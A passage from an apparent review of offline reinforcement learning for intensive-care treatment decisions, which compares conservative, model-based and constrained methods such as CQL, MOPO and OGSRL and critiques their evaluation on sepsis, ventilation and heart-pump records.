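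In the vasopressor example, if the algorithm drew 333 records of each dose, every dose would have a frequency of 1/3. The CQL correction would then be zero, and the estimated value of the high dose would return to 1.00 for any α. Repeating the same five patients about 67 times would remove the penalty for scarce data without adding any evidence about the dose.

For sepsis, the same team used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and the usual 25 dose combinations. The estimated return was 0.095 for clinicians, 0.175 for CQL with α = 1, 0.203 with α = 0.1, and 0.210 with the strongest sampling. Over three random splits, the standard deviation was 0.075 for α = 0.1 and 0.035 for the sampling, so these results do not establish which version of CQL is better. Intermediate values of α scored lower than either end of the range, so reducing caution did not steadily improve the estimated return.

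### Newer applications: diuretics and steroids

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called PROP-RL and applied it to a simpler decision, whether to give a loop diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys) on a given day. They used records of 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by patients who needed extra oxygen, training on data from 2015 to 2018 and testing on data from 2019. PROP-RL combines BCQ with a pessimistic model that discourages the policy from entering poorly known states, and it leaves the decision to clinicians when the choice seems to make little difference to survival.

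The policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states and recommended their majority choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians gave only about a third of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that the policy would reduce mortality from 6.2% to 5.7% across all test patients, with a 95% interval for the reduction from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of those two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction from 0.38 to 2.75 points. Patients in those states had signs of mild kidney impairment, which may be why clinicians often withheld diuretics, and the estimated benefit could partly reflect reasons for withholding them that were missing from the records.

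The team also removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. Without deferral to clinicians, every policy was unusable because it departed so far from recorded practice that its effective sample size fell below 10% of the validation data. BCQ and the pessimistic model were still in place, so on this dataset they were not enough to produce a policy that could be evaluated from the records.

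Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used CQL to recommend daily steroid doses. They trained the policy on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV, with α fixed at 0.5, and tested it on 372 patients from eICU. The policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day, it recommended them for 55% of MIMIC-IV patients, while clinicians treated 63%. In eICU, the figures were 22% and 47%. CQL keeps a policy close to practice in the training data, and the larger gap in eICU suggests that the policy may not stay as close to practice at other hospitals.

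The study excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, so all its evidence about withholding the drug comes from patients who received it at some other time. This is weak support for a policy whose main recommendation is to use less. The reported values are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for clinicians in MIMIC-IV, but with rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of patients dying, the average return should be about 0.23. A second version of the reward added up to 0.15 per day for improving organ function and blood sugar, but even the maximum on all seven days would raise the average only to about 1.3. They call the policy hypothesis-generating.

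### Comparing the methods on the same patients

Most studies test one conservative method against clinicians or an older algorithm. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods, IQL, CQL and EDAC, on the same ventilation records from 12,572 patients in MIMIC-IV, eICU and the European database HiRID. EDAC trains several Q-networks and lowers a treatment's value where the networks disagree. The study measured each method's estimated return and its coverage, a score for how closely the recommended settings resemble those recorded for similar patients. Higher is better for both.

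| Policy | Estimated return | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The ranking by estimated return is exactly the reverse of the ranking by coverage. EDAC may have found better treatment, or its estimated return may be the least reliable because its policy departs furthest from the data. Yousuf and colleagues warn that fitted Q-evaluation can overestimate returns when the distribution shift is large, and they consider IQL the policy clinicians are most likely to adopt.

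The comparison does not show that IQL is inherently safer than CQL, because the CQL policy chose from binned settings that the team then converted back to exact numbers. The same conversion made IQL's coverage about as poor as EDAC's.

The study also used a cruder safeguard. Before training CQL, the team removed every combination of the six binned ventilator settings that did not appear in the data, leaving 1,870 of 26,880. They reasoned that an algorithm might select an unseen combination despite the conservative penalty. They also note that the policy can still choose an unsafe combination if clinicians used it.

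### Do conservative policies only imitate clinicians?

Critics raise two conflicting objections to these methods. One, discussed in the previous section, is that the methods restrain treatments but not the states that follow, which Kumar and colleagues concede for CQL. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) describes the shift between training data and real use as largely unaddressed in ventilation research, including DeepVent. Kondrup and colleagues tested DeepVent on patients with at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% at the start of ventilation, and its values hardly changed. But those patients came from the same hospital's records, and their states had not resulted from DeepVent's own treatment.

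The objection applies more strongly to BCQ than to CQL. The policy from the previous section gives a litre of fluid at six steps in a row, whereas clinicians gave a litre in 10% of decisions and less in the other 90%. BCQ with a 10% cutoff allows the litre every time, because it is 11% as common as the alternative. CQL with two options and α = 0.01 subtracts 0.04 from the litre's estimated value at each step. The Bellman update carries these deductions back to earlier steps, which lowers the estimated value of the whole course by about 0.23 at the first decision. The common treatment also gains a little value, so the policy would choose the six litres only if they appeared to improve survival by roughly 26 percentage points. This discourages long runs of unusual treatment, but the deduction is based on how rare each dose is and doesn't account for whether anyone knows how to treat a patient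 who has already received five litres.

*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines CQL with a transformer, a network that processes the patient's earlier course as well as current measurements, so that it can distinguish patients with different treatment histories. Developers can also add a guardian, a classifier that flags unfamiliar combinations of patient state and treatment.

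The other objection is that a policy kept this close to the records can only repeat what clinicians already do. The diabetes results support this objection at α = 1, where CQL intensified treatment more slowly than the clinicians it learned from. In 58 of 60 states, the PROP-RL policy either left the decision to clinicians or recommended their majority choice.

Defenders reply that small improvements that are well supported by the data are the right aim for a system that cannot experiment on patients. Clinicians often treat similar patients differently, so the records contain more than one treatment for them, and a policy can gain by consistently choosing the better one. It can also combine good decisions from different patients, such as the first day of one patient's care and the second day of another's. Kostrikov and colleagues found that IQL was much better at this in simulated mazes than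 methods that improve on recorded behaviour only once.

The reply is persuasive about what to aim for. In the two states where PROP-RL departed from the majority, for example, about a third of patients received the recommended drug, and doctors can examine and test such a specific proposal. But good support in the data does not show that a treatment was safe or that it caused the patients' recovery.

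How far a policy departs from clinicians' decisions depends on settings such as α, which the studies chose differently. Nambiar and colleagues chose the settings with the highest estimated return. Yousuf and colleagues kept the 10% of training snapshots with the best coverage, then chose the one with the highest return. Lee and colleagues required a minimum effective sample size. Choosing settings by estimated return alone can undo the protection that conservative methods provide, because the estimates are least reliable for policies that depart furthest from the records. In the vasopressor example, choosing α this way from the same 1,000 decisions would have led to a value below 0.003, and the policy would have given patients the high dose.

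## Does learning a model of the patient help?

BCQ, CQL and IQL estimate how good a treatment is without predicting what it will do to the patient's blood pressure. A model-based method first learns from the records how patients respond to treatment, then trains a policy on simulated patients. The AI Clinician was a simple case. Its model of the patient was a table of transition probabilities, and it used policy iteration to plan with that model.

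### Training on simulated patients

Newer methods replace the table with neural networks. Applied to sepsis, *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) would train a network on every recorded step to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and treatment. The network predicts a probability distribution because similar patients respond differently to the same dose. The program then takes a real patient's state from the records, uses the current policy to choose a dose, draws the next state from the network's prediction, and continues from that state for a few steps. The policy trains on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, and the improved policy is used to simulate the next batch of patient courses.

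A patient model helps mainly by letting the policy train on treatment sequences that no clinician followed. In the earlier example, the policy gives a litre of fluid at six steps in a row. BCQ and CQL train only on recorded states, so they learn almost nothing about a patient who has already received five litres. A patient model can simulate such a patient, and the developer can then penalise the policy for reaching states for which the model had little training data. The model also learns from every change in blood pressure, whereas a survival reward arrives only once per stay.

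Yu, Thomas and colleagues took data from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best attempt in the data scored 1,809 under the new reward. The best method without a model reached 1,070, and MOPO reached 4,017. But a robot's joints obey the same physics whether it runs or jumps, whereas patients are less predictable. For example, fluid that raises blood pressure at one litre may build up in the lungs at three.

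This freedom is also dangerous because the simulator is itself subject to extrapolation error, and a policy trained to maximize predicted return tends to exploit the errors that make a treatment look better than it is. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in simulated robots. A policy trained in a model without safeguards at first did about as well as BCQ, but in three of the four robots its performance could then fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that it was exploiting the model's errors.

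### Three forms of caution

MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty of that prediction, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.90 for a high vasopressor dose, with an uncertainty of 0.30, and 0.80 for a low dose, with an uncertainty of 0.04. With λ = 0.5, the high dose scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and the low dose scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. The low dose is now preferred, as it would be for any λ above about 0.38.

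If the error estimate u never understates the model's error and the penalty weight λ is large enough, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return. A policy that maximises it should then do about as well as the clinicians or better, because the model is usually accurate for the treatments they gave. The penalty is meant to track the model's error rather than how rare a treatment is, so a rare dose with a predictable effect could keep most of its estimated value, unlike under CQL.

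MOReL instead uses a cutoff to separate known from unknown pairs of state and treatment. Kidambi and colleagues train four models and compare their predictions for each pair. If any two predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold, the pair counts as unknown. A simulated course that reaches an unknown pair moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it remains and receives a large penalty at every step. If the uncertainties in the example measured this kind of disagreement, a threshold of 0.20 would end the course at the high dose and let it continue at the low dose. The AI Clinician used a crude version of this rule, deleting transitions seen fewer than five times. OGSRL, the method of Yan and colleagues, also limits where a simulated course may go.

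The size of the HALT penalty matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, also ends simulated courses when they enter unknown regions, but with a reward of zero. That would be dangerous if survival earned +1 and death −1. A patient more likely to die than to survive has a negative expected return, so ending in an unknown region with zero would score higher. The policy would learn to steer the sickest patients towards treatments whose effects are unknown.

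Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, do without an uncertainty estimate. They apply CQL's idea to simulated data, lowering values on simulated steps and raising them on recorded ones. When the values are in a table, the update is

Q = y − α · (ρ − d) / m

For each state-treatment pair, ρ is its share of the simulated steps, d its share of the recorded steps and m its share of the mixed training data. As in CQL, y is the Bellman target and α scales the deduction. If a pair makes up 2% of simulated steps but only 0.1% of recorded ones, and training draws equally from both, then m is 1.05% and the update subtracts 1.81α. A pair that makes up 1% of simulated steps and 3% of recorded ones gains α. With this equal mixture the deduction cannot exceed 2α, whereas CQL subtracted almost 66α from the high dose in the vasopressor example. COMBO's deduction also covers unfamiliar states, because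 ρ includes the states that the policy's earlier choices produce.

Researchers have compared these methods mainly on robots. Yu, Kumar and colleagues collected scores for 12 datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last column gives the scores for one dataset, in which half the data came from an expert at hopping.

| Method | Average of 12 datasets | Hopping robot, half expert data |
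|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 25.1 | 111.9 |
| CQL | 54.9 | 111.0 |
| MOPO | 36.7 | 23.7 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | 108.7 |
| COMBO | 66.8 | 111.1 |

A model helped on average if the method used it well. But on the half-expert data, plain copying did as well as any other method, and MOPO lost most of the skill in the records. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suspect that a narrow range of recorded actions makes it harder to learn a model that generalises. Hospital records probably have the same problem, because trained clinicians avoid most possible doses.

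The scores for MOPO and MOReL may also be too favourable. Yu, Kumar and colleagues note that earlier teams commonly chose settings by testing policies in the true environment, which a hospital cannot do. They chose COMBO's settings using only the recorded data and the learned model, picking those that gave simulated steps the lowest values relative to recorded steps.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

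In practice, MOPO trains several networks and sets u to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

Suppose the high dose's uncertainty should be 0.30 but is estimated at 0.10. The high dose's penalised reward is then 0.85, above the low dose's 0.78, so the policy chooses the high dose again. They advise a larger λ when the estimate is too low, and here any λ above 1.67 would restore the right choice. But a developer who cannot test the policy cannot directly tell that the estimate is too low. If the estimate for the high dose fell to 0.04 or less, no λ would correct the choice, because the low dose would be penalised at least as much.

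The bootstrap could not show that the five patients survived by chance, and those same patients could lead all the networks to the same confident prediction. MOReL has the same weakness, because networks that make the same mistake do not disagree.

Overestimating the model's error makes the policy too conservative. The standard deviation that MOPO uses includes ordinary variation between patients, so a well-documented dose with variable effects still incurs a large penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MOPO-style methods usually measure disagreement between networks instead, which reflects a lack of data more than natural variation.

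Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested MOPO's estimate of the model's error on the jumping task and on a task in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle. The estimate predicted the true error poorly in both. They could measure the true error because the true environment was also a computer program, but nobody can measure it for a dose that no patient has received.

None of the three methods is designed to detect confounding, and networks trained on the same confounded records may all predict the same wrong effect. *Medical world models* (2026) cautions that a wrong simulator can amplify bias, and lists clinicians' behaviour and individual institutions' habits among the sources of confounding.

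### Learned models and physiological equations

Medical researchers often call a learned simulator a world model. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) built one for sepsis and ventilation from hospital records alone. Their network uses irregularly timed measurements and the time since each one to predict how the patient's condition will change. They trained the policy first on real patient courses extended by a few simulated steps, then on wholly simulated ones.

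Xu and colleagues present this order of training as a safeguard. It gives the policy a realistic start, but the second phase still depends on the model's predictions being accurate for courses that no patient followed. They report mortality 11.19% and 5.83% lower than under clinicians in their two tasks. Both figures are estimates from past records, not from patients treated using the policy.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) introduces SepsisAgent, which pairs a large language model with a world model built from 20,092 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. The world model predicts how the patient would respond to each candidate treatment, both during training and in use. A prediction error that led to poor treatment choices in training would therefore do so again with real patients. The language model also receives only the average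 predicted next state, with no information about how widely patients might vary around it.

Physiological equations restrict what a model can learn. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, used a simple description of the circulation for sepsis. In their equations, mean arterial pressure is

P = SV × F × R / 60

SV is stroke volume (the blood the heart ejects per beat, in ml), F is heart rate per minute, and R is the resistance of the blood vessels. With invented values of 70 ml, 90 beats and a resistance of 0.5, the pressure is 52.5 mmHg. To reach the usual target of 65 mmHg, a vasopressor would have to raise the resistance to about 0.62, or fluid would have to raise the stroke volume to about 87 ml.

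The pressure reading alone does not show which of the two has failed, so a network estimates the hidden quantities from the patient's history and earlier treatments. The fixed equations then convert these estimates back into blood pressure and heart rate, and training reduces the mismatch between the calculated and recorded values. The team also blanked out 10–25% of the inputs at random so that the network could not just copy the current reading.

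The method uses physiology to estimate the patient's state, then learns Q-values directly from recorded steps rather than training a policy on simulated patients. The resulting policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians gave them about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that some families had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment and that the training data did not include those decisions. The policy's uncertainty also rose as patients approached death. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not claim that the policy would improve outcomes.

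These equations describe the arteries but not the lungs, so three litres of fluid that raised the stroke volume would look like an improvement even if they harmed the lungs. Kidambi and colleagues suggest that representations based on physics can extend the region in which a model is reliable, but there is little medical evidence to test this. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most research in the field used past records, addressed one narrow task or had not reached clinical testing.

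### Digital twins and circular testing

A digital twin is a model of one particular patient that updates as new measurements arrive. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, add that it must predict the effects of specified treatments and report its uncertainty. They consider the most convincing cardiac twins to be those for rhythm disorders, which doctors have used to locate the tissue to destroy. In these cases, the anatomy is stable and the treatment is a single procedure.

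Li and colleagues review research on pumps that support a failing heart, a harder problem because the patient changes from hour to hour and staff adjust drugs and pump together. They found three studies of digital twins, simulators or learned policies for these pumps. One, with 211 patients, only forecast blood pressure, and the other two evaluated policies inside a learned twin. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, 2025) reports that a policy for gradually reducing pump support achieved 28% more reward than other offline methods.

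According to Li and colleagues, that study had 379 patients and tested the twin's forecasts on patients held out from training, which is a sound test of forecasting. But it estimated the policy's value inside the same twin. The reward combined measures of circulation with a weaning score and a penalty for abrupt changes, so the 28% does not measure survival. Because all the patients already had a pump, the data cannot show who should receive one.

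Li and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot independently confirm a policy optimised against it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten pump settings each have a true survival rate of 70%, and that a simulator estimates these rates with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy will choose the setting with the highest estimate, which will be about 7.7 points too high on average. The same simulator will then show survival rising to about 77.7%, although true survival remains 70%. A second simulator with unrelated errors would show no gain on average. But two simulators built from the same records tend to share errors, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would still show an average gain of about 3.8 points.

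Testing the twin on held-out patients does not solve this problem, because it shows only how well the twin forecasts under the settings that clinicians chose, and the policy's claimed benefit comes from choosing different ones. One person searched the literature for this narrative review, so it may have missed studies, but this argument does not depend on how many there are.

A defender of model-based methods could reply that a pessimistic model avoids this circularity. In Kidambi and colleagues' theory, a policy's value in the pessimistic model is roughly a lower bound on its real value, and in their robot experiments it never substantially exceeded the real value. On this argument, a policy that beats clinicians even under pessimistic assumptions should also beat them on the ward.

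This is right in theory, but it depends on correctly identifying where the model's predictions are unreliable. Roboticists can check that by running the robot, as *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) does for a method that uses MOPO's penalty. For patients, researchers could use a simulator built from independent physiological knowledge, like those in diabetes research, whose errors would at least have a different origin from the learned model's. They would still need evidence that real patients respond as the simulator predicts.

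## How are safe regions and clinical limits built in?

A learned patient model can make errors that go undetected, so many developers also restrict the policy. Some confine it to states and treatments that the records cover, and others impose limits based on medical knowledge. Papers tend to call both kinds "safe", although the evidence behind them differs.

If clinicians at one hospital routinely gave septic patients two litres too much fluid, the extra fluid would lie well inside the *supported region*, because the records would contain thousands of examples of it. A *clinical limit* comes from medical knowledge instead, such as a rule that blood oxygen saturation should not fall below 92%. It can forbid care that was common in the records, but only if someone thought to include the rule. A *trial-tested range* has the best evidence behind it, because researchers assigned the treatments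 and then recorded the outcomes. Kondrup and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they compared DeepVent's recommendations with ventilation ranges from clinical trials. But those trials tested the ranges and not DeepVent, which also recommends when to change a setting and how to combine it with the others.

OGSRL (Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning) learns a region of states and treatments that Yan and colleagues call "clinically validated" in their abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The classifier that draws the region uses only how often similar states and treatments occur in the records, not whether the patients recovered, so the description blurs the distinction between common treatment and clinically validated treatment. The team also adds separate clinical limits, partly because the records may contain unsafe treatment.

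### OGSRL: reward within limits

OGSRL models sepsis treatment as a *constrained* Markov decision process. This is the ordinary process with one or more costs c_j added, each with a cap c̄_j. The policy has to solve

maximise E[ Σ γʰ r(s_h, a_h) ]

subject to E[ Σ γʰ c_j(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ c̄_j for every j

where h counts the time steps. If the costs were simply part of the reward, a policy could accept low oxygen in exchange for a large enough gain elsewhere. A cap rules out that exchange once the policy has used up its allowance.

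Each four-hour step has two continuous treatment variables, the fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose. The reward is 1/SOFA, where SOFA is a 0-to-24 score that sums the dysfunction of six organ systems. The costs concern oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour, or 160 ml per step for an 80 kg patient. Yan and colleagues took both thresholds from sepsis and kidney injury guidelines.

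Because the reward uses the reciprocal of the score, halving a severe score of 20 adds 0.05 to the reward at that step, while halving a score of 2 adds 0.5. The largest gains in reward therefore come from improving patients who are already nearly well.

The caps also apply to averages. For example, suppose each step below 92% counts as 1, with no discounting, and the cap is an average of half a step per patient. A policy meets this cap if 95 of 100 patients never fall below 92% and the other five each spend ten steps (40 hours) below it. A clinician would read 92% as a minimum for every patient, but the optimisation limits only the total number of steps below it across all patients.

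### The guardian

The guardian is a classifier for pairs x = (s, a) of patient state and treatment. In the theory, it draws the smallest region that still holds nearly all the recorded pairs. The region consists of every x with q(x, θ) ≤ 1, where

q(x, θ) = e(x)ᵀ P(θ) e(x)

Here e(x) lists the variables and their products up to a chosen degree d, and P(θ) is a matrix of adjustable coefficients. With two variables and d = 1, the boundary is an ellipse. Higher degrees let it bend around the data. Training solves

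minimise log det P(θ)⁻¹ subject to (share of recorded pairs with q > 1) ≤ α_c

The first expression is a proxy for the region's volume, and α_c is the share of the records the region may leave out.

If the 1,000 vasopressor decisions were the whole dataset and α_c were 1%, the region could exclude ten of them. Excluding the five high doses should shrink the region most, because they lie furthest from the rest, and the guardian would then mark the high dose as out-of-distribution. With α_c at 0.4%, the region could exclude only four decisions, so at least one high dose would have to stay inside and the dose would count as supported. In real data, the allowance covers all patients together, and the most unusual 1% of pairs probably includes pairs from many of the sickest patients.

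The guardian's output ĝ is 1 outside the region and 0 inside it, and OGSRL treats this output as one more cost:

E[ Σ γʰ ĝ(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ c̄_g

The left side is the expected number of steps outside the region, with later steps discounted. The chance of ever leaving the region cannot exceed the expected number of steps outside it, so without discounting, a cap of 0.05 would let at most 5% of patients leave the region. With γ = 0.99 over 20 steps, late departures count for less, so up to about 6% of patients could leave it.

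Unlike BCQ and CQL, OGSRL can directly penalise unfamiliar patient conditions, such as having already received five litres of fluid. Yan and colleagues took this idea from control engineering, where a controller keeps a machine within a known set of states.

OGSRL applies these constraints only during training, on simulated patients, and does not include a check at the bedside. Yan and colleagues contrast it with *shielding*, in which software monitors each action in use and intervenes before an unsafe one. The difference matters when a patient arrives in a state that is rare in the records. No treatment can move that patient inside the region at the first step, so the training budget does not protect them. A hospital could still run the classifier at the bedside and leave treatment decisions for flagged patients to their clinicians.

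### The test on 18,923 stays

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, using five random splits into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data. They compared CQL, a variant of CQL from Nambiar and colleagues, and two model-based methods, TRPO and CPO. TRPO improves a policy in small steps, and CPO does the same while staying within the cost caps. They ran each method with and without the guardian; CPO with the guardian is the full OGSRL.

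In the table, agreement is the share of decisions in which the policy's doses were within a set distance of the clinician's. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who died.

| Method | Agreement, no guardian | Agreement, with guardian | Estimated mortality, no guardian | Estimated mortality, with guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.789 | 0.909 | 4.86% | 5.53% |
| CQL variant | 0.827 | 0.827 | 4.81% | 5.17% |
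| TRPO | 0.00004 | 0.571 | – | 2.32% |
| CPO | 0.00004 | 0.549 | – | 1.38% |

The estimate for standard care was 6.32%, so OGSRL's 1.38% is 78% lower. The published abstract also reports this reduction, along with a 51% increase in reward.

Without the guardian, the model-based policies agreed with clinicians in about four out of 100,000 decisions. Unguarded CPO changed the fluid dose by an average of 49,200 from one step to the next, compared with 648 in standard care. If these figures are in millilitres, as is usual for this dataset, the average change was about 49 litres. Yet the policy was subject to the limits on oxygen and urine, and in the simulator it reduced the number of steps that broke them.

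A likely explanation is that the simulator predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases, an approach called k-nearest neighbours. No recorded patient received 49 litres, so the nearest cases are patients who received ordinary large doses, and the simulator would predict outcomes similar to theirs. A clinical limit on the patient's predicted condition is unreliable when the prediction is wrong.

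For CQL, the guardian raised both agreement and estimated mortality. The mortality estimate rose by 0.67 percentage points, not much more than plain CQL's standard deviation of 0.54 across the five splits, but it rose for the CQL variant too. Yan and colleagues write that guardian-enhanced policies further reduced mortality estimates, which is not true of either version of CQL. The guardian may have blocked some better treatments. It may also have kept the policy away from states where the simulator underestimated mortality, in which case the higher estimate is more accurate.

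The 1.38% figure calls for caution because no patient received treatment from the policy. Each simulation started from the state of a real test patient. The policy chose the doses, and each next state was drawn from the nearest-neighbour model until the simulated patient died or the course ended. A course has 20 steps, or 80 hours, so later deaths do not count, whereas the AI Clinician's reward depended on survival to 90 days.

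TRPO and CPO also trained in a nearest-neighbour simulator of the same kind. Li and colleagues criticise this kind of circular testing in research on heart pumps. CQL learned from recorded steps, not in a simulator, so the gap between its 5.53% and OGSRL's 1.38% may partly reflect OGSRL's familiarity with the test. Yan and colleagues also say the simulator was built from the complete dataset, which would include the test patients.

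Another problem is that the patient state omits blood pressure. Its 13 features, which the team selected mainly for their correlation with SOFA, include oxygen measurements, urine output, bilirubin and age. The policy therefore doses a drug meant to raise blood pressure without data on the patient's pressure. The guardian cannot detect an unusual pressure either. Because clinicians did know the pressure, it is also a plausible source of confounding.

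Compared with standard care, full OGSRL reduced steps with low oxygen by 49.8% and steps with low urine output by 19.6%. The remaining shortfalls are consistent with clinical limits that apply to averages. TRPO with the guardian had no explicit limits but still reduced urine shortfalls by 19.0%, so the urine limit contributed little here. Guarded CQL reduced oxygen shortfalls the most, by 59.4%, but the CQL policies increased urine shortfalls. Yan and colleagues suggest that urine output responds too slowly for methods without a patient model.

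Yan and colleagues also measure how often a policy intensifies treatment when oxygen or urine output is too low. OGSRL did so in 44.8% of these steps, compared with 13% for plain CQL. They call this "appropriate" intensification, but the only treatments available are fluid and vasopressors, and more fluid can harm a patient with low oxygen if their lungs are already filling with it.

### What the proofs cover

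Yan and colleagues also prove that the guardian's region lies inside the true supported region with high probability. In their preprint, the theorem limits the chance of failure to

exp(−2N²(α_c − α))

where N is the number of recorded pairs and α is a probability level smaller than α_c. The proof in the appendix ends with a different expression:

exp(−2N(α_c − α)²)

Only the second formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result that the proof uses. If α_c exceeds α by 0.01 and the acceptable chance of failure is 5%, the stated formula requires 13 recorded pairs, while the second requires about 15,000.

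A large database can supply 15,000 pairs, but Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent observations, and successive steps from one patient are not independent. If each stay counts once, the 60% of stays used for training give N ≈ 11,350 and a bound of about 10%. The proof also relies on the inference that one region lies inside another because its volume is smaller, which does not hold in general, since a small circle can lie outside a large one.

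The experiments used a different guardian because, according to Yan and colleagues, the original problem becomes difficult to solve on large datasets. With 15 variables, e(x) already has 3,876 terms at degree four. The new guardian uses a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bump at every recorded pair and adds the bumps up. A search finds the density below which a chosen share of the recorded pairs falls, and the guardian rejects any pair with a lower density. This is a reasonable approximation, but the theorem about the polynomial region does not apply to it.

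A second set of results bounds the error in the policy's estimated value. One term in the bound is

√( log(1/δ) / (N h²ⁿ⁺ᵐ) )

where δ is the accepted chance of error, h is now the width of the kernel bumps, n is the number of state features and m the number of treatments. In the sepsis study, 2n + m is 28. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 80 billion recorded steps. Another term covers what may happen after the first H steps. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, it alone is about 82 times the largest return that any policy could earn. A bound that wide rules nothing out. The theorems do explain why the method should improve with more data, but they don't certify the policy that came out of this dataset.

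### Penalties instead of a budget

Other guardians subtract a penalty from the reward. Tumay's method for weaning patients off heart pumps subtracts λ(τ − log p), where p is the estimated density of a state-treatment pair and τ is the threshold for familiar data. If τ = −10, the reward for a pair with log p = −12 falls by 2λ. But the reward for a very common pair with log p = −6 rises by 4λ, so the policy receives extra reward for typical care whether or not that care helped.

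Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, removed the bonus and limited the penalty:

u = tanh( max(τ − log p, 0) )

The deduction is λu, and p now refers to the treatment together with the predicted next state. The common pair gets no bonus, and the pair with log p = −12 loses 0.96λ. A much less familiar pair, with log p = −30, loses only slightly more, about 1.00λ. Capping the deduction at λ keeps training stable, but it also lets a predicted gain larger than λ outweigh the deduction, however unfamiliar the pair is.

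The same paper compares kernel density estimates with four neural-network methods for estimating density. Better detection of unfamiliar pairs generally led to better policies when the environment behaved predictably. In less predictable settings, a conservative penalty with a poor density estimate did better. Developers of medical systems therefore can't assume that improving the guardian will make the policy safer.

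Most patients in the pump data received enough pump support and stayed stable, so the records contain few unstable patients on a low pump level, and a supported region tends to leave them out. A guardian can keep a policy away from this combination of instability and low pump level because it is rare, but it cannot be used to determine at what point a low level becomes dangerous.

### Limits on treatments and limits on patients

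Software can guarantee that its own recommendations stay within a limit. If the limit is one litre of fluid per step, a single line of code can replace any larger dose with an allowed one. Software cannot guarantee a limit on oxygen saturation in this way, because saturation depends on how the patient responds.

Clinical rules can apply during training, at the moment of treatment, or both. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026) proposes both. Its first stage combines IQL with penalties for breaking clinical constraints and sets their strength by Lagrangian optimisation. In general, this technique raises the penalty while the policy exceeds its violation limit and lowers it when the policy is below that limit. The second stage is a filter that checks recommendations when the policy is in use.

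Filtering a policy's actions only after training can leave the patient with a poor plan. In a hypothetical case, a policy recommends a low vasopressor dose now, to be followed by a high dose four hours later, with an expected survival of 85%. The filter blocks the high dose, so the patient receives two low doses and expected survival falls to 75%. Two medium doses would have satisfied the filter and given 80%, and the policy would have found this plan if it had been trained under the same rule.

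Clinical rules are difficult to write because many of them seem too obvious to state. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) notes that a policy without common-sense constraints may recommend excessive doses or abrupt changes of treatment. Its method infers the constraints from clinicians' past decisions, which saves work and may recover rules that nobody wrote down. But a limit inferred from behaviour is closer to a supported region than to medical knowledge. If every clinician in the records gave two litres too much fluid, the inferred limit would permit it.

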